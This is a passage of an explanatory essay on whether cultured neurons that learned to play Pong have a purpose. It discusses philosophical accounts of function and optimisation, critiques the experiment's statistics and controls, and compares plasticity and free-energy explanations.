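# Learning in cultured neurons, and the difference between purpose and optimisation

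## What does it mean to say that a system has a purpose?

In October 2022 researchers in Melbourne and London reported that a layer of living brain cells in a dish had learned to play a simple version of Pong, the early video game in which a player slides a paddle up and down to meet a bouncing ball. In *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022) wrote that the cells organised their own activity "in a goal-directed manner". Brett Kagan, who led the work, is chief scientific officer of Cortical Labs, a company that hopes to build computing devices out of living neurons. Within months other neuroscientists objected in print. The disagreement is partly about what the cells did and partly about what it means to call something goal-directed, and further recordings from the cells will not settle the question of meaning.

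### Neurons on a chip

A neuron is a cell that passes signals to other cells. When it receives enough input it fires, sending a brief electrical pulse along its length that affects the neurons connected to it. Neurons do this in brains and in cultures, which are living networks of neurons that researchers grow in a dish. Kagan and colleagues took some of their neurons from the brains of mouse embryos, with about 800,000 cells on each chip, and grew others from human stem cells. In nutrient fluid, such cells grow branches, connect with one another and, after some weeks, fire spontaneously.

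The neurons sit on an electrode array, a chip whose tiny electrical contacts both stimulate them and record their firing. The chip has thousands of these contacts, according to Scientific American's *Neurons in a Dish Learn to Play Pong*. Software called the interface connects the array to the game. It turns the ball's position into pulses at a few chosen contacts, and firing elsewhere on the chip into paddle movements.

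The culture's firing moves the paddle, which changes what happens in the game and therefore which pulses the culture receives next. Engineers call an arrangement like this, in which a system's output alters its later input, a closed loop. A person balancing a broom on an open palm is in a closed loop with the broom. Watching a film of a falling broom is an open loop, because nothing the viewer does changes the next frame.

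Thirty neuroscientists signed the best-known objection, *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), which disputed the claim that the cultures showed "intelligent and sentient behavior". In *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*, Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) replied that they had meant such words in a technical and deflationary sense. In their field, "surprise" means a quantity from information theory and a "belief" is a probability distribution. They cited a count of at least 71 definitions of intelligence and suggested that future papers include glossaries.

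That is a fair suggestion, but their letter has no entry for "goal-directed". The 2022 paper puts the term in brackets after "intelligent", as if to explain that word. A reader who accepts every technical definition in the letter still has to ask what "goal-directed" means.

### Four things that ordinary speech runs together

People say that the heart is for pumping blood, that a bottle cap is there to keep the water in, that a thermostat is trying to keep the room warm and that a neighbour is saving for a house. These sentences are similar, but each is true for a different reason.

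A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function, or what it is for. *Teleological Explanations* (Zerella, 2025) uses this example to show that the distinction needs explaining, since hearts do both. One popular explanation looks to history. Hearts exist today partly because the pumping of earlier hearts kept animals alive long enough to breed, while the noise contributed nothing. The philosopher Larry Wright put this idea in a general form in 1973. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) summarises it: the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z and Z is a result of X's being there. Noses happen to hold up glasses, but that is not their function because it is not why noses exist.

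Zerella objects to the historical explanation on the grounds that a person's heart pumps that person's own blood, whereas the pumping that helped to bring the heart into existence moved the blood of ancestors. Robert Cummins, another philosopher, left history out and took a part's function to be its contribution to something the whole can do. None of these views requires the heart to want anything, and none does much to show that a culture's purpose is to play Pong. Mice have neurons because neurons helped earlier mice to survive, but moving a simulated paddle played no part in that survival.

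Optimisation is any process that tends to push some quantity up or down, whether or not anything represents that quantity. (To represent something is to have a part that stands for it, as a dot on a map stands for a town.) A designer who tries several bottle caps and keeps the ones that leak least is optimising. The resulting cap is a product of optimisation but does not optimise anything itself.

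It is hard to define what makes a system an optimiser. A system can make a quantity much higher than it would be if the system were absent or behaved at random, and still not be optimising that quantity. Filan's example in *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* is a bottle cap, which keeps in water that would otherwise spill or evaporate. The cap is only a rigid object, and the optimiser was whoever designed it. Filan grants that this example is easy to explain away, because "rigid object" is plainly a simpler description of a cap than "optimiser".

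He therefore uses his own liver as a counterexample. A liver is complicated, and without it he would die and earn nothing. Given how the rest of his body works, his liver could do little differently that would make him much richer. So the tempting definition implies that his liver is optimising his bank balance, which is absurd.

Filan concludes that a good definition of "optimiser" has to refer to the mechanism inside a system as well as its results. In a later review of his post, he added that he knew of no definition that did this and avoided his counterexamples. The word's meaning is therefore somewhat imprecise.

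The difference matters for any experiment in which performance improves. Kagan and colleagues ran three pilot studies, revised the interface between them, and saw longer rallies once the stimulation carried more information about the ball. The researchers were optimising the set-up, and their changes produced some of the gain from one pilot to the next. An improvement within a single session, under one set of rules, would need another explanation.

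A thermostat does optimise. It measures the room's temperature, compares it with a setting, and switches the heating on when the room is too cold. If someone opens a window, the heating runs for longer. One commenter on Filan's post proposed three ingredients for an optimiser: some sensing of the thing in question, at least two ways of acting on it, and a link between the sensing and the acting that tends to improve some score. The thermostat has all three, whereas the cap senses nothing and can do only one thing. The thermostat is also a product of design, and its makers may optimise its price while the device itself optimises the temperature.

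Behaviour is goal-directed in a broad sense if it tends towards an end state and adjusts when disturbed. In *Teleology*, Tugby (2024) counts the thermostats in his home as arguably goal-directed in this sense. Some writers think goal-directedness involves nothing more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics (the study of control in animals and machines), argued with two colleagues in 1943 that calling an animal's or a machine's behaviour goal-directed means only that feedback controls it.

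Others require more for a system to have a purpose. Tugby himself doubts that scientists who explain things by their functions take every goal-directed system to be a purposeful agent. A 2019 machine-learning paper by Hubinger and colleagues, quoted in the essay *There are meaningful distinctions between evolution and other processes*, defines "optimiser" more strictly, as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective it represents explicitly. A thermostat does no such search, so it isn't an optimiser by this definition.

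The neighbour puts money aside every month, turns down a holiday, and moves her savings when another bank offers a better rate. She does this because she wants a house and believes that the money will get her one. An explanation that leaves out the house omits one of the causes of her behaviour. Zerella makes the same point about someone who walks to the refrigerator for food. If an aunt died and left the neighbour a house, she could stop saving that afternoon. She wouldn't have to continue for months until she learned from the results that saving no longer helped her.

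The essay *Optimisation* makes a related distinction between two reasons something may be good at achieving an outcome. A process may have selected its behaviour for achieving that outcome, or predictions about how to achieve it may guide the behaviour. Bacteria develop resistance to an antibiotic through selection, because the drug kills the susceptible ones and the rest multiply, without any bacterium having to foresee anything. The saver's behaviour, by contrast, is guided by predictions. Many real cases are a mixture, and every system that predicts came from some process of selection.

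A purpose is a goal that a system has and acts to achieve. The saver has one if anybody does. People disagree about whether a thermostat has one and, if it doesn't, what it would need to have one.

### Learning from consequences

Learning can make behaviour look aimed at a goal, which makes it harder to tell whether a system has a purpose. Suppose a hungry rat is in a box where pressing a lever delivers a food pellet whenever a lamp is lit. At first the rat presses the lever by accident, but over the following hours it presses more and more when the lamp comes on. The pellet is a reinforcement, a consequence that makes the response before it more likely to recur. The change in the rat is stimulus-response learning, a lasting change in how a system responds to a given stimulus, caused by past consequences or pairings.

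The trained rat may press because it expects food and wants it, much as the saver wants the house. Or the light may now trigger the pressing because food followed pressing in the past, and the coming pellet may play no part. Presses per hour would rise in both cases, so counting them can't distinguish the two explanations. One way to do so is to spoil the food and see whether the rat still presses.

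Reinforcement in this sense is defined by its effect on behaviour, so it need not be pleasant. The cultures got no food or anything like it, and Karl Friston, a co-author of the Pong study, stresses in Monash University's *Brain cells in a dish learn to play Pong* that they "have no sense of reward and punishment". The researchers instead followed a hit with predictable stimulation and a miss with unpredictable stimulation. If predictable pulses make the firing that came before them more likely to recur, they still count as reinforcement.

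Saving, as in the saver's case, can also be automatic. A bank's program might look at a customer's account each night and move anything above £1,000 into savings. The savings grow, though more slowly after an expensive month. But nothing in the program represents a house or a date by which to buy one. It applies the same rule every night to that night's balance. People contrast purpose with this kind of activity, which adjusts from moment to moment so that some quantity improves, while nothing in the system keeps to a goal.

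The saver also adjusts from moment to moment, so adjusting can't disqualify the program from having a purpose. It is hard to say what more she has, and what observation of a dish of cells would show whether the cells have it.

### Purpose and feeling

The researchers used "sentience" in the title of the Pong paper to mean responsiveness to sensory impressions, rather than the capacity to feel, which is what most people mean by it. Kagan, Duc and colleagues (2022) give this definition in *Neurons Embodied in a Virtual World* and distinguish sentience from consciousness, the state in which there is something it is like to be the creature. Kagan told Scientific American that the neurons show no signs of consciousness.

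Their illustration is blindsight, a condition in which people take in visual information and act on it while reporting no experience of seeing. It shows that a well-aimed response can occur without any reported experience of its object. It does not show that a being with no experience at all could have purposes, because a person with blindsight is awake and has many other experiences as well as purposes. The meaning of "purpose" does not settle whether a being must feel in order to care about an outcome, so philosophers who think it must would need to argue for that. A creature might also feel warmth or pain and pursue nothing. So evidence that a culture acts for an end would not by itself be evidence that it feels, and a lack of feeling would not by itself mean that it has no ends.

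### Smaller questions

"Do the neurons have a purpose?" is too broad to answer as a single question, but it can be divided into smaller ones that evidence or argument can help answer.

- Did the cells learn? A score can rise because the whole culture has become more active, or because the interface happens to favour it, and neither of those is learning.
- If they changed, towards what? "Hitting the ball" is how a person watching the screen would put it. Takuya Isomura, a neuroscientist at the RIKEN research institute in Japan, told Scientific American that it was not yet clear whether the neurons were making their surroundings predictable or responding to some other aspect of the signals.
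- Did they act because of the outcome? Kagan described the experiment to WNYC's *Brain cells in a lab dish learn to play Pong* as allowing the cells "to know the outcome of their actions". Receiving a signal after an action is less than knowing its outcome, and the trained rat shows how wide the gap might be.
- Whose goal was it? People chose the game, decided which firing would move the paddle up and which down, and decided what would follow a miss. Kagan and colleagues themselves write of "externally defined goal-directed behavior".
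- Did it last? A learned change may be gone by the next day. Even a permanent one would fall short of what the saver does when she turns down the holiday, which is to keep to an end while something more attractive is on offer.

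## What did the neurons do in the Pong experiment, and why?

The cultures got better at Pong within twenty-minute sessions but seem to have kept none of that improvement for the next session. The evidence that play improved is fairly good, but the evidence about why is much weaker, and the proposed explanations differ on what, if anything, the cells' firing was changing towards.

### How a culture plays

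The mouse cells came from the cortex, the outer layer of the brain. Kagan and colleagues grew the human cortical neurons from stem cells, which biologists had made by reprogramming skin cells. Mouse cultures were ready to play after about ten days, while one type of human culture took about eighty.

The array could record from 1,024 of its contacts at once, but only eight delivered stimulation, which encoded the ball's position. The contact that pulsed indicated how far the ball was above or below the paddle (a place code). The pulse rate indicated the ball's distance from the paddle's side, rising steadily from 4 pulses a second at the far wall to 40 when the ball reached that side (a rate code).

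The stimulated area contained 626 of the recording contacts, and the other 398 made up two "motor regions". Every 10 milliseconds the software counted the spikes, or firings, in each motor region. More activity in one region moved the paddle up, and more in the other moved it down. Each region was split into separate patches, which were meant to stop the stimulation from steering the paddle directly. The layout was the same for every culture, so the cells had to adapt to it.

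Few cultures fire equally in both regions, and an uneven one would have moved the paddle in only one direction. The software therefore scaled each region's activity towards 20 spikes a second. This helped, but cultures with very uneven firing still never beat the controls.

When the paddle met the ball, all eight contacts pulsed together at 100 pulses a second for a tenth of a second, and play continued. When it missed, the culture received four seconds of pulses at random contacts and random times. These pulses had twice the voltage of the other pulses, enough in theory to make a neuron fire whatever state it was in. Four seconds without stimulation followed, then the ball set off again in a random direction.

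*Biological Neurons Compete with Deep Reinforcement Learning in Sample Efficiency* (Khajehnejad, Razi and colleagues, 2024), a later comparison of cultures with learning algorithms, reports an average of about 69 rallies per session. If the shocks and pauses lasted the full eight seconds after every miss, they took up roughly nine of the twenty minutes.

### The comparison with controls

In each of 399 sessions, Kagan and colleagues compared the first five minutes with the last fifteen. Their main measure was average rally length, the number of hits per miss.

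| Group | What moved the paddle | Sessions | Longer rallies later in the session? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse neurons | Firing, with stimulation from the game | 101, from 9 cultures | Yes (t = 6.15, p ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁸) |
| Human neurons | Firing, with stimulation from the game | 138, from 11 cultures | Yes (t = 10.44, p ≈ 4 × 10⁻¹⁹) |
| Medium only | Electrical noise on a chip with fluid but no cells | 80, from 6 chips | No |
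| Rest | Firing of cultures that received no stimulation | 42, from 20 cultures | No |
| Simulated noise | Random numbers in software | 38, from 3 random seeds | No |

The chips without cells guard against an electrical artefact. A stimulating pulse can reach the recording contacts, and the software may mistake it for firing. In a pilot study, the method for screening out such pulses was unreliable, so the team replaced it with one that ignores all motor activity whenever a pulse goes out. The rest sessions show how well a culture plays when its spontaneous firing controls the paddle, and the simulated noise shows how often a randomly moving paddle hits the ball. The team also tried kidney-derived cells that do not fire, and saw no improvement.

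By the last fifteen minutes, both kinds of neuron had longer rallies than every control group. Both also had fewer "aces", rallies in which the paddle missed the first ball, than earlier in the session. The drop was modest in the mouse cultures (p = 0.008), which did not end with significantly fewer aces than the empty chips.

Long rallies, with more than three hits in a row, also became more common in both kinds of culture. The paper is inconsistent about the final comparison with the three control groups. In the main text, the mouse cells outperform all three and the human cells outperform only the simulated noise, but in a figure caption the human cells outperform all three. The main result doesn't depend on this comparison, but long rallies are a poor measure to rely on.

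The cultures probably didn't improve just by moving the paddle more, since the simulated noise moved it most and scored no better than the other controls. The cultures' overall firing rate also stayed level through the session, so a general rise in activity can't explain the gain. Over the first five minutes, the two motor regions gradually fired a little less in step with each other, as steering requires, but this trend was very weak, with time accounting for about 1% of the variation.

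The researchers did not assign cultures to conditions at random, and they knew which condition they were running. The paper's justification is that experimenter bias did not influence the controlled environments they worked in, but this largely assumes what it needs to show. They did hide the conditions before the final analysis where they could.

### How large was the gain?

A p-value of 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ measures how unlikely a difference at least this large would be if nothing had changed, not how well the cultures played. A small improvement can have a tiny p-value if it appears in enough sessions.

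The paper's main text gives these test statistics, but the average rally lengths appear only in plots and a supplement. Dividing t by the square root of the number of sessions gives a rough size for the average gain, as a fraction of its standard deviation (the typical spread from session to session). The result is about 0.6 for the mouse cells and 0.9 for the human cells. If the gains followed a bell curve, roughly a quarter of mouse sessions and a fifth of human sessions would have shown no gain.

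The number of sessions also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The p-value for the human cells is about what a test would give if it treated the 138 sessions as independent, but those sessions came from eleven cultures. Nine sessions with one culture provide less evidence than one session with each of nine cultures. A test with one data point per culture would almost certainly give a much higher p-value.

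The cultures changed quickly on little experience, but they didn't play Pong well. The blog post *Brain Cells Playing Pong* (2022) describes their play as "Better than chance, but otherwise not very well." Khajehnejad and colleagues compared the cultures with three standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, which adjust an artificial neural network by trial and reward. Each algorithm got about 70 rallies, as many as a culture gets in one session. The cultures reached longer rallies and, unlike the algorithms, lengthened them significantly. But 70 rallies is very little training for these algorithms, and all three learned the game when they had 11,000.

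The human cells improved the most, but their gain is also hard to interpret because in the first five minutes they did worse than the mouse cells, the empty chips and random noise. Part of the gain brought them up to the level of the controls, and the rest took them above it. The first part might only reflect an initial handicap wearing off. Kagan and colleagues suggest that the poor start was "maladaptive control of the paddle or perhaps an exploratory behavior", but it isn't possible to tell which from the scores.

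Only the rise above the controls shows better-than-chance play, and it is necessarily smaller than the total rise. Comparing the human cells with the controls over the final fifteen minutes is therefore a better guide to what the cells achieved than their change from beginning to end. The same caution applies to Khajehnejad and colleagues' report that human cells had the highest relative improvement, because a percentage gain looks large when the starting point is low.

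### Changing the feedback

A second set of 486 sessions tested whether the consequences of hitting and missing mattered. Kagan and colleagues ran three sessions a day for three days and scored the cultures against their own play at rest. There were three conditions:

- *Stimulus*: the game as before, with a predictable burst after a hit and random pulses after a miss.
- *Silent*: after a miss, all stimulation stopped for the same length of time, and the ball then restarted in a random direction. Hits no longer produced a burst either.
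- *No feedback*: the software recorded a miss, but the ball bounced off the wall behind the paddle and play went on. The stimulation reporting the ball's position continued.

Rally length increased significantly within sessions only in the stimulus condition (t = 7.48, p ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹²). In the last fifteen minutes, the stimulus cultures did best, followed by the silent cultures and then the no-feedback cultures. The gap between stimulus and silent was larger than the gap between silent and no-feedback. Kagan and colleagues concluded that information about the ball is not enough for a culture to learn, and that it also needs feedback on what it does.

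This is probably right, but the silent condition removed both the random pulses after misses and the burst after hits, so its weaker result can't show which of them had improved the neurons' play.

The paper calls the no-feedback condition an open loop, but it may have been open only with respect to hits and misses. The place code represents the ball's position relative to the paddle, so if it worked in the usual way, moving the paddle still changed which contact pulsed next. The result would then be more specific than the paper's description, showing that a culture can affect its own stimulation and still not improve if a miss makes no difference to what follows.

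The team found no reliable improvement from one day to the next. The cultures appeared to relearn the game in each session, which Kagan and colleagues attribute to cortical cells not specialising in long-term memory. Stimulus-response learning has to last, so a change that the culture has to make again in each session is a borderline case.

### Plasticity without a target

The most modest explanation is ordinary plasticity, in which activity strengthens or weakens synapses, the junctions between neurons. According to *An Overview of In Vitro Biological Neural Networks for Robot Intelligence*, any stimulation can do this, and the effect on the network's output is fairly random.

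Random changes wouldn't improve play on their own, so the explanation needs something that favours the useful ones. Kagan and colleagues mention the possibility that the rapid burst after a hit stabilises the culture's existing connections, while the random pulses after a miss disrupt them. Connections that produce hits would then last longer than those that produce misses.

If someone shakes a tray of marbles whenever they lie in the wrong pattern and leaves it alone when the pattern is right, the marbles will tend to end up in the right pattern without any of them aiming at it. In the Pong experiment, the interface would do the shaking. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study* (2022), Tara Spires-Jones, a neuroscientist at the University of Edinburgh, praised the work but found the results unsurprising, since networks of neurons in the brain change in response to input and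 feedback.

If this explanation is right, cultures in the silent condition shouldn't improve, because they receive no burst to stabilise connections and no random pulses to disrupt them. They should play about as well as cultures with no feedback. They didn't improve significantly, but they ended up playing better than the no-feedback cultures, which this explanation doesn't predict.

A defender could reply, perhaps correctly, that several seconds of quiet after each miss also affect synapses. But nobody has specified in advance how much each pattern of stimulation should strengthen or weaken connections, so the explanation can fit most results after the fact. Khajehnejad and colleagues also note that the opaque chips prevented a robust study of how the cultures learned.

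### Learning by stimulation avoidance

Sinapayen, Masumori and Ikegami (2017) offer a more definite explanation in *Learning by stimulation avoidance*. They wanted to explain earlier experiments in which researchers trained cultures by switching off a stimulus whenever the desired response appeared. Their explanation relies on spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a rule that biologists have observed in animals from insects to humans. The connection from neuron A to neuron B gets stronger if A fires within 20 milliseconds before B, and weaker if A fires within 20 milliseconds after B.

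Suppose an electrode makes neuron A fire every 10 milliseconds, and any firing of neuron B switches the electrode off.

1. A fires at 0 milliseconds.
2. B happens to fire at 5 milliseconds. A came first, so the connection from A to B gets stronger, by about 0.08 in the units of the simulations that Sinapayen and colleagues ran.
3. If the electrode were still on, A would fire again at 10 milliseconds. This would be 5 milliseconds after B, and the connection would lose about as much as it had gained.
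4. But B has switched the electrode off. The loss never comes, and the connection keeps its gain.

The next time the electrode stimulates A, B is slightly more likely to fire and end the stimulation. Suppose instead that B's firing switches the electrode on, so B fires at 0 milliseconds and A at 5. Because A fires second, the connection from A to B weakens, and with repetition B stops responding to A. In both cases, the network comes to behave in ways that reduce stimulation. This result can be called avoidance, but it doesn't require either neuron to register that stimulation is bad.

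Sinapayen and colleagues found both effects in a simulated chain of three neurons. They then connected a simulated network of 100 neurons to a simulated robot whose sensors stimulated the network near walls. After training, the robot spent 43% of its time close to a wall, compared with 64% for a robot whose network received constant stimulation. *Neural Autopoiesis* (2020) provides some evidence from living cells too. The cultures' time to escape a stimulus fell quickly when their activity could end it, but they tended to ignore the stimulus when their activity could not.

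This mechanism is hard to apply to Pong. Nothing a culture does can shorten the four seconds of random pulses. The firing that put the paddle in the wrong place may have happened long before the miss, but the timing rule only connects events no more than 20 milliseconds apart. Sinapayen and colleagues also found that this kind of learning requires suppressing network-wide bursts, in which all the neurons fire together, and the cultures that played Pong were prone to synchronised bursts.

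A more serious problem is that a miss did not obviously bring more stimulation than a hit. After a miss, the culture received random pulses at 5 a second for four seconds, or about twenty pulses if that rate is the total across contacts, followed by four seconds of silence. In eight seconds of ordinary play, signalling the ball's position alone would take between 32 and 320 pulses, so a culture that simply avoided pulses would do better to miss. The pulses after a miss were stronger, which may matter, but Sinapayen and colleagues stress the timing of stimulation over its intensity.

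This problem is especially serious in the silent condition, where a miss immediately stopped all stimulation. If cultures strengthen whatever firing comes just before stimulation ends, the silent cultures should have learned to miss, or at least have done worse than cultures for which a miss changed nothing, but they did better.

An extension of this idea might explain why random pulses, rather than predictable ones, train a culture to act, though it does not explain the silent result. In the simulated networks of *Predictive Coding as Stimulus Avoidance in Spiking Neural Networks* (2019), inhibitory neurons, which make other neurons less likely to fire, learned to suppress an input that regularly followed a signal. A network can therefore escape the effects of predictable stimulation without acting, but it cannot escape random stimulation this way.

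### Minimising surprise

Kagan and colleagues designed the experiment around the free energy principle, Karl Friston's proposal that one can describe perception, learning and action in all organisms as ways of keeping sensory input unsurprising. Active inference applies the principle to systems that act. These systems can reduce surprise by revising their expectations or by acting to change the input.

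"Surprise" here is a number. If a model gives an input *o* the probability P(o), the surprise of that input is −ln P(o). An input with probability 0.9 has a surprise of about 0.1, and one with probability 0.01 has a surprise of about 4.6. Calculating P(o) exactly means adding up every possible hidden cause of the input, which is usually too hard. Variational free energy is a more manageable substitute. Let *s* stand for the hidden causes and Q(s) for the system's current guess about them, in the form of a probability distribution. Then

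F = average over Q of [ln Q(s) − ln P(o, s)]

and, because P(o, s) = P(s | o) × P(o), this is the same as

F = −ln P(o) + (distance of Q(s) from P(s | o)).

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It can't be negative, which gives the basic inequality:

F ≥ −ln P(o).

Free energy is never lower than surprise, and equals it only when the guess is as good as it can be.

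Suppose a pulse has two possible causes, which are equally likely before it occurs. The pulse has a 90% chance of occurring under the first cause and 10% under the second, so its overall probability is 0.5 and its surprise is 0.69. If a system still assigns the causes equal probability after the pulse, its free energy is 1.20. Updating to the correct probabilities of 90% and 10% lowers free energy to 0.69, and no further updating can reduce it. The system can then lower it only by acting so that more probable inputs arrive.

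In Pong, hits keep the input orderly and misses bring random pulses, so active inference predicts that a culture will come to control the paddle so that it hits the ball. Kagan and colleagues stated this prediction as their hypothesis and it came true, which is some evidence for active inference. It is only weak evidence against the plasticity explanation, which predicts the same improvement.

The silent condition seems more favourable to the principle. A miss still sent the ball off in a random direction, so missing remained less predictable than hitting, though by a smaller margin than when random pulses followed. With no feedback, the ball's starting direction determined its path whether or not the paddle met it, so hitting did not make the path more predictable. The principle therefore accounts for the observed order of stimulus, silent and no feedback, unlike the other two explanations.

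But Kagan and colleagues present this only as "one interpretation" of the result, and it is incomplete. Sinapayen and colleagues refer to the "dark room paradox", the worry that a system which minimises surprise could do so by cutting itself off from all input. In the silent condition, a miss led to four seconds without a pulse, which is about as predictable as input gets, so one might have expected cultures to learn to miss.

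A defender can answer that surprise depends on what the system expects, and that a culture adapted to stimulation may find silence surprising. Kagan and colleagues note that minimising average surprise may be too simple, because active inference concerns the free energy expected to follow an action. This answer is reasonable, but without a model of what the culture expects, nobody can calculate whether the silence should outweigh the random restart. The team did not test such a model against the Pong cultures, and listed this as future work.

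### Testing the principle without a game

Takuya Isomura and colleagues have fitted models of this kind to cultures that weren't playing a game. These cultures had to separate mixed signals, like following one speaker at a noisy party. In *Cultured Cortical Neurons Can Perform Blind Source Separation*, they found that rat cultures could do this. Isomura and Friston then asked whether the cells' responses matched those of an ideal observer who updates beliefs correctly (*In vitro neural networks minimise variational free energy*, 2018).

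Isomura, Kotani and colleagues (2023) reported the strictest test in *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks*. Two hidden sources switched on and off at random and determined the pulses at 32 contacts. Half of the contacts followed the first source 75% of the time and the second 25%, and the other half did the reverse. Across 100 sessions, some neurons came to respond mainly to one source and some to the other.

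The researchers used only the first ten sessions to estimate the model each culture was operating under. They then calculated how its connections should change to reduce free energy. The error in predicted connection strengths stayed below 4% up to session 100, and the model also predicted more than 80% of the neuronal responses in that session. Drugs that made the cultures more or less excitable disrupted learning, as the model had predicted on the assumption that excitability encodes a prior belief that the sources are usually on or usually off.

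These predictions are impressive, and they answer a common complaint about the free energy principle. Isomura and colleagues concede that the principle can arguably describe any biological data. A description that would fit any data explains little, so they predicted later sessions from earlier ones.

This experiment is limited as evidence about Pong for two reasons. The cultures could not act on the sources, so it tests whether cells learn about their input, not whether they change it to make it less surprising. The method also works because the equations for a simple neural network with a certain form of plasticity are equivalent to those for minimising free energy. A successful prediction therefore supports that form of plasticity as much as it supports describing the cultures as having beliefs. Isomura and colleagues would reply that the free-energy principle predicts the right form,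 since simpler plasticity rules fail at the task. Even so, "the synapses follow this rule" and "the culture minimises free energy" may describe the same process, in which case plasticity and free energy are not rival explanations.

### What the entropy measurements show

Kagan and colleagues did look for signs of surprise in the Pong cultures. They divided the chip into 18 clusters of contacts and calculated the entropy of the firing in each. Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is. If the probability of a spike in a short interval is p, the entropy is

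H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 0 when a spike is certain or impossible and reaches its maximum of 1 when p is one half.

As Kagan and colleagues had predicted, entropy was lower during play than at rest, and it rose after the random pulses that followed a miss. It didn't change at the corresponding moments during rest, when no pulses arrived.

This shows that random stimulation makes the cells' firing less orderly. That would be likely on any theory, because irregular pulses strong enough to make neurons fire tend to produce irregular firing. The result doesn't show that the cultures changed their play *in order to* reduce the disorder, or even that reducing it trained them. The theory is also about surprise, meaning how improbable an input is under a model, whereas the researchers measured the variability of the cells' output as a stand-in.

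Entropy, the stand-in for surprise, predicts the wrong result in the silent condition. Adjusted for the number of spikes, it rose even higher after silence than after random pulses. If entropy tracks surprise, silence was the more surprising consequence of a miss, and the neurons should have learned more from it than from random pulses, but they learned less. Kagan and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch, distinguish the entropy of the firing from that of the stimulation, and call their findings supportive but not conclusive.

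The adjustment itself may be partly responsible. When spikes are rare, entropy *per spike* rises as firing falls, from about 3.6 when p is 0.2 to 4.7 when p is 0.1. If the cells fired less while stimulation was off, the adjusted figure would tend to rise whether or not anything had surprised them.

The stimulation after a miss was less predictable than the burst after a hit, but it also had double the voltage and lasted forty times as long, and any of these differences could have mattered. Isomura told Scientific American that the important next step was to explain in detail "what kind of stimuli can actually make that difference". One way to start would be to follow every miss with four seconds of pulses that are just as strong but come in a fixed, repeating order. If unpredictability is what trains the cultures, these pulses should lose much of their effect as the order becomes familiar.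 If strong pulses train them by disrupting connections, the fixed order should work about as well as the random one.

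## Do other experiments show learning, and is it the cells that learn?

Cultured neurons have learned tasks other than Pong, but the learning usually fades within an hour or two, and success depends heavily on how researchers connect the cells to the task. In several experiments, the software around the cells was learning too. This is a particular problem for a widely publicised 2026 demonstration with the video game Doom, whose published evidence doesn't show that the cells learned anything.

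### Early experiments

Goded Shahaf and Shimon Marom first demonstrated learning from feedback in cultured cortex, according to Schottlender, Zhou and colleagues (2026) in *Synthetic Biological Intelligence*. In work reported in 2001, they chose an electrode that rarely picked up firing just after a stimulus elsewhere in the dish. They repeated the stimulus slowly until the chosen electrode picked up a response often enough, stopped for a few minutes, and then began again. Over successive rounds, the required response tended to come sooner. The interface only had to deliver one repeated stimulus and stop it at the right time, so little outside the cells could have produced this improvement.

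In the same year Thomas DeMarse, Steve Potter and colleagues gave a culture of rat neurons a simulated body, called an animat. Software sorted the culture's firing into patterns and assigned a movement to each, and the cells received stimulation as feedback about the animat's movements and collisions. *Shaping Embodied Neural Networks for Adaptive Goal-directed Behavior* describes early work of this kind as control "without a specifically defined goal". It adds that some other animats avoided obstacles or followed objects through fixed responses, without learning. DeMarse later connected cultures to a flight simulator, and the review *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction* says they learned to keep the aircraft stable.

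In 2006 Daniel Wagenaar, Jerome Pine and Potter published a study that tested whether several kinds of stimulation, some based on earlier reports of success, caused lasting changes in how their cultures fired and responded. The changes after stimulation were no larger than those that happened spontaneously, except with a new method that used background stimulation to quiet the network-wide bursts. Because cultures drift, a change after training is poor evidence of learning unless one knows how much the culture would have changed anyway. The study doesn't show that cultures can't learn.

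Two years later Douglas Bakkum, Zenas Chao and Potter had more success by letting software search for stimulation that worked. A culture's firing moved an animat, and the researchers chose a target direction. When the animat went the wrong way, the software delivered a pattern of training pulses, and over time it used patterns more often if they tended to be followed by improvement. The culture needed fewer and fewer of these pulses. After two hours of training, the change in its responses remained detectable for 80 minutes.

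Bakkum, Chao and Potter then replayed an effective sequence of pulses without regard to what the culture was doing, and it had no significant effect. The pulses worked only when their timing depended on the culture's behaviour, which is good evidence that feedback mattered. However, the software was also getting better at choosing pulses while the culture improved.

### Where an improvement can happen

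Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Neurocomputation*, give a useful way to separate the parts of such a system. In a simplified version of their notation, if x is the current situation in the task, then

action = D(B(E(x))).

E is the encoding, which turns the situation into stimulation. B is the culture, which turns stimulation into firing, and D is the decoding, which turns firing into an action. Feedback is further stimulation that depends on how well the action worked and is meant to change B.

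The score can rise because of a change in E, B or D, but only a change in B is learning by the cells. Suppose a culture always fires on its left side when the ball is high and on its right side when the ball is low. If the decoder initially maps left-side firing to "down" and right-side firing to "up", the paddle always goes the wrong way. If the decoder then learns to swap its two outputs, the score goes from terrible to perfect, even though no synapses have changed.

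Some researchers do this deliberately in reservoir computing, where they leave the tissue as it is and train software to read useful answers from its complicated responses. Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues, in *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids*, mention systems of this kind that classify snippets of speech. The tissue contributes to the result without having to learn anything.

Experiments with cultures differ in how much of the interface can change:

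| Task | Encoding | Decoding | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Fixed | Fixed, apart from scaling for uneven firing | Fixed rule |
| Finding food on a grid | Fixed in each trial, after a search through 1,296 settings | Fixed | Fixed rule |
| Balancing a pole | Fixed after people chose the neurons | Fixed after people chose the neurons | Software learned which neurons to stimulate |
| Recognising digits | Several methods tried | Trained first, then frozen | Fixed rule |
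| Doom | Run by software | Trained during play | Run by software |

### Searching for settings that work

Zhou and colleagues, many of whom work at Cortical Labs, gave cultures the task of steering a simulated animal to food on a grid of 36 squares. At each step the animal can go forward, turn left or turn right. A sensor indicates whether the smell of food is strongest on the left, straight ahead, or on the right or behind.

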